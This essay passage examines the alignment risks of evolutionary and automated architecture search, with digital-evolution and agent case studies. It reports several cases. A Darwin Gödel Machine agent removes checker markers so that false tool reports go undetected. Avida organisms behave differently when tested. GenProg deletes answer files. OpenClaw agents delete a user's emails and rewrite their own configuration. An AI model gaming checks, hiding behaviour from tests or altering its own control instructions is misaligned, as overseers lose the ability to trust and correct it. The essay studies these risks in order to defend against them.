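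None of this shows that alignment is easy, and Pope doesn't claim it does. Most people keep the values they have learned, even when those values conflict with the reward that helped form them. For example, they would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible reward but killed a family member. But Pope finds people's values fairly predictable from their experiences. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably won't want a future without them.

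This is a good reply to anyone who uses evolution to predict the results of ordinary training. It helps much less with brute-force search over architectures, which resembles evolution in the respects Pope considers important. An outer process selects designs, each design learns from scratch, and the search usually discards what the design learned. Pope estimates that a human brain updates itself about 1.2 billion times in a generation, while evolution takes one step. Similarly, the 20-million-parameter candidate described earlier learns from a billion tokens before the search uses its score.

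Pope expects developers to avoid such a process because it wastes computing. He writes that to repeat evolution's result, they would have to create an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. The poor returns from architecture search support his prediction, but they don't make the process safer if somebody runs it anyway.

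How closely the search resembles evolution depends on what it varies. In most architecture searches, people choose the training data and the measure of error, so they have some control over what the networks learn to pursue. In Clune's proposal, the search would also design the learning algorithm and the environments. It would then shape something like the brain's sense of reward, and people would influence the result only indirectly, by setting up the search that designs the training.

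Others think Pope dismisses evolution too completely. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have nothing to learn from it. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because new cases rarely work in exactly the same way. His objection seems right. Evolution is at least proof that selection for one thing can produce a planner that wants another, although we can't infer from it how often this happens.

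*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* denies that evolution failed to align humans. Measured by how widely human genes have spread, human intelligence was a huge success. Fewer than 10 million people were alive before agriculture, and there are now more than 8 billion. However, this shows only that people's wants have served their genes well so far. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in many rich countries, where people have the most freedom to choose. An AI system's early success would be similarly weak evidence of lasting alignment if its goals matched its makers' goals only while it had few other options.

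### Scores that missed the purpose

A search can also go wrong without producing anything that plans. If the score doesn't quite measure what people want, even a very simple candidate can get a high score without doing it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of this. Peter Krcah, for example, bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures soon scored nearly ten times better than before. They were long poles with heavy heads that kicked off and fell over, swinging their feet into the air.

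A program called GenProg evolved repairs for faulty software, scoring each repair by the number of tests it passed. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program and checked only that the output was in order, it made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the faulty test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

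The case closest to deceptive alignment involved very simple digital organisms. Charles Ofria, who worked on the Avida experiments described earlier, wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them.

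Ofria made the test inputs as random as those in the main environment. Some organisms then evolved to randomly skip the tasks that sped them up. An organism that skipped them half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test and could still be fast afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line in the main environment. The organisms were not aware of being tested, so selection alone was enough to produce different behaviour in the test.

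Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such results occur. Researchers usually noticed because the result was absurd and they could watch it or read the code. A subtler failure in a large network could be much harder to spot.

Systems guided by language models have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce how often agents falsely reported using a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checker relied on, although its instructions prohibited this. The false reports continued, but the checker no longer detected them.

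Better scoring seems to make agents' gains more reliable. AIDE² scored its agents on hidden data. Srikanth and colleagues later gave them the unrelated task of speeding up small GPU programs, and checked whether the gains held when those programs ran inside real training. The original agent's gains were misleading in 55% of 38 tests, compared with 32% for the final agent and 39% for the one Weco's engineers had built. The search had never selected agents for how they did on this check. The samples are small, and nobody knows which of the rewrites caused the improvement.

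The final agent also contained a patch for a scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. The repair was harmless, but it shows that the search could alter part of its own evaluation. It would be safer to keep the scoring code where no candidate can change it.

### Whether near misses would come first

People could correct many of these mistakes if general intelligence arrived gradually, but some AI safety researchers worry that it would arrive suddenly. For example, a company might run an architecture search with ten times the usual budget and get a generally intelligent system, even though no earlier search had come close.

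A simple argument suggests that this is unlikely. Suppose one design in 10^10 is generally intelligent and one in 10^9 is nearly so. A search that picks designs at random would find ten near misses, on average, before its first success:

chance of success before any near miss = 1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

The real ratio could be far larger. Suppose a design has 1,000 settings with ten options each, and only one combination is generally intelligent. Then 9,000 combinations have exactly one setting wrong, and about 40 million have exactly two wrong. If most of those work almost as well, near misses are so much more common that a search would almost never find the perfect design first. A random search with a tenth of the budget would probably have found some of them.

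This argument assumes that designs similar to the right one are almost as capable. In Avida, the first program to perform the EQU function in the best-studied population lost that ability if any one of 35 instructions was removed. Many of the programs most similar to it therefore couldn't perform EQU at all. If general intelligence needs several parts that are useless separately, a search might show little sign of progress until the last part is in place.

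Unlike random sampling, a search that builds on its best candidates would copy and alter a near miss as soon as it found one. It might then reach general intelligence in the same run, perhaps only a few days after the near miss.

An automated search records scores, so a near miss serves as a warning only if its score stands out and someone investigates. If the search tests small versions of each design, one that would be generally intelligent at full size might score only slightly better than the others. The first clear sign might come when the company trains the winning design at full size.

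Developers would have another chance to notice an unusually capable design during full-size training. Even an excellent architecture has no abilities before training, which would take weeks for a candidate the size of Grok 4. Developers could test the network every few hours and stop training if its abilities rose unexpectedly fast. They would have less time if the design learned much more efficiently than today's networks, and that efficiency is one of the main reasons to search for new designs.

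Some people cite human history as evidence that AI capabilities could jump suddenly, since human abilities grew enormously while brains hardly changed. Pope attributes that growth to culture, which let each generation pass on some of what it learned instead of losing nearly all of it at death. He estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. He sees no comparable loss of learning in ordinary AI development. His account of human history may be too simple, because many other animals also learn from their parents.

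A blind architecture search wastes most of what its candidates learn, because it discards the weights of almost every one. If a candidate developed a way to pass on what it had learned, progress could speed up sharply. Guided searches already keep written records of earlier experiments, so such a change would help them less.

A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* raised another possible cause of a jump. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself board games by playing against itself and became better than any person within days. The commenter thought a system with much broader abilities might improve as quickly once it could learn by itself. Another commenter replied that this would take a large, sudden advance in algorithms, and saw no special reason to expect one in this area. That reply is less reassuring about brute-force search, because a successful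 search might itself be such an advance.

Language models are already near misses in a broader sense, because they match or exceed most people at many kinds of mental work. But people designed their architecture, so they are little evidence about what a blind search would find first. They also show that companies may respond to a near miss by selling it and building a stronger one.

### Systems that never stop changing

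Checking a system once isn't enough if it keeps producing new things. In 2020, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman described this as a tension between control and creativity. Open-ended search is useful because it can produce things nobody thought to ask for, but this also makes harmful results hard to rule out in advance. They proposed studying the problem in artificial worlds, where mistakes would do little harm.

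Hughes and colleagues argue that open-ended systems should aim for knowledge that people can understand and benefit from. A superhuman system might keep learning from outputs that people could no longer follow, so for safety they prioritize what human observers can learn. They consider open-endedness essential for superhuman AI and think new discoveries will also help people manage its risks.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at a leading machine learning conference, argue that safety work must come before anyone deploys open-ended agents. They describe how a safety check can expire:

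expected harm of an early product ≤ ε, but expected harm of a later product > ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable risk, and the inspector estimates both harms from the system's output so far. In the earlier example, a workshop adds a new kind of part each week. An inspector who had studied the first eight machines would be unfamiliar with 42 kinds of part in the fiftieth.

However, the same inspector would find only one unfamiliar part in the ninth machine. An open-ended system may stay manageable for a long time if people can inspect each product before the next one appears. The danger grows when the system makes products faster than people can study them, as an automated search over millions of designs would.

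Unpredictability isn't always dangerous. AlphaGo repeatedly surprised experts, but it could only play Go. Sheth and colleagues accept that novelty alone doesn't imply misalignment. They worry mainly about agents with memory, tools and access to the outside world, and they describe early signs of trouble in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. Another set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent was open-ended by the formal definition, but the second case shows how a system can alter the instructions meant to control it.

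A search may become dangerous before anything it finds is deployed. The GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files did so during its evaluation. A search for general intelligence would run many unfamiliar programs, and the most capable might be able to do harm during testing. Its operators would need to isolate the candidates from the start.

### Using search to solve alignment

Automated search might also help make AI systems safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

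This is strong evidence that guided search can help when researchers can already measure the problem. A learned optimiser with the wrong objective is harder to address this way, because it may score perfectly on every available measure. A search for lower deception scores might find methods that hide deception from the test, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine hid false reports from its checker. Researchers could reduce that risk by judging the final methods with tests the agents never saw.

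Search could also help create those tests. A maze with a blue door separates a program that heads for doors from one that heads for red things. A program like POET, which generates obstacle courses, could look for situations in which apparently identical AI systems behave differently, though people would still have to decide which behaviour was right.

Current models are weak at that kind of judgment. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

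Weak judgment matters more when there are many proposals. Suppose agents write 1,024 proposals and a judge compares them in pairs, eliminating half in each of ten rounds. If the judge is right 60% of the time, the best proposal has a 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, chance of surviving all ten rounds. At 77% accuracy, the chance is about 7%. The real odds should be better, since an excellent proposal is easy to tell from a terrible one, but a weak judge would still waste much of the agents' work.

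A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* said that systems that teach themselves can improve only where they are better at recognising good work than at producing it. In mathematics, for example, a computer can check a proof that was very hard to find. Alignment researchers can check for some measurable failures, but they don't yet have a comparable way to establish what a system is trying to do.
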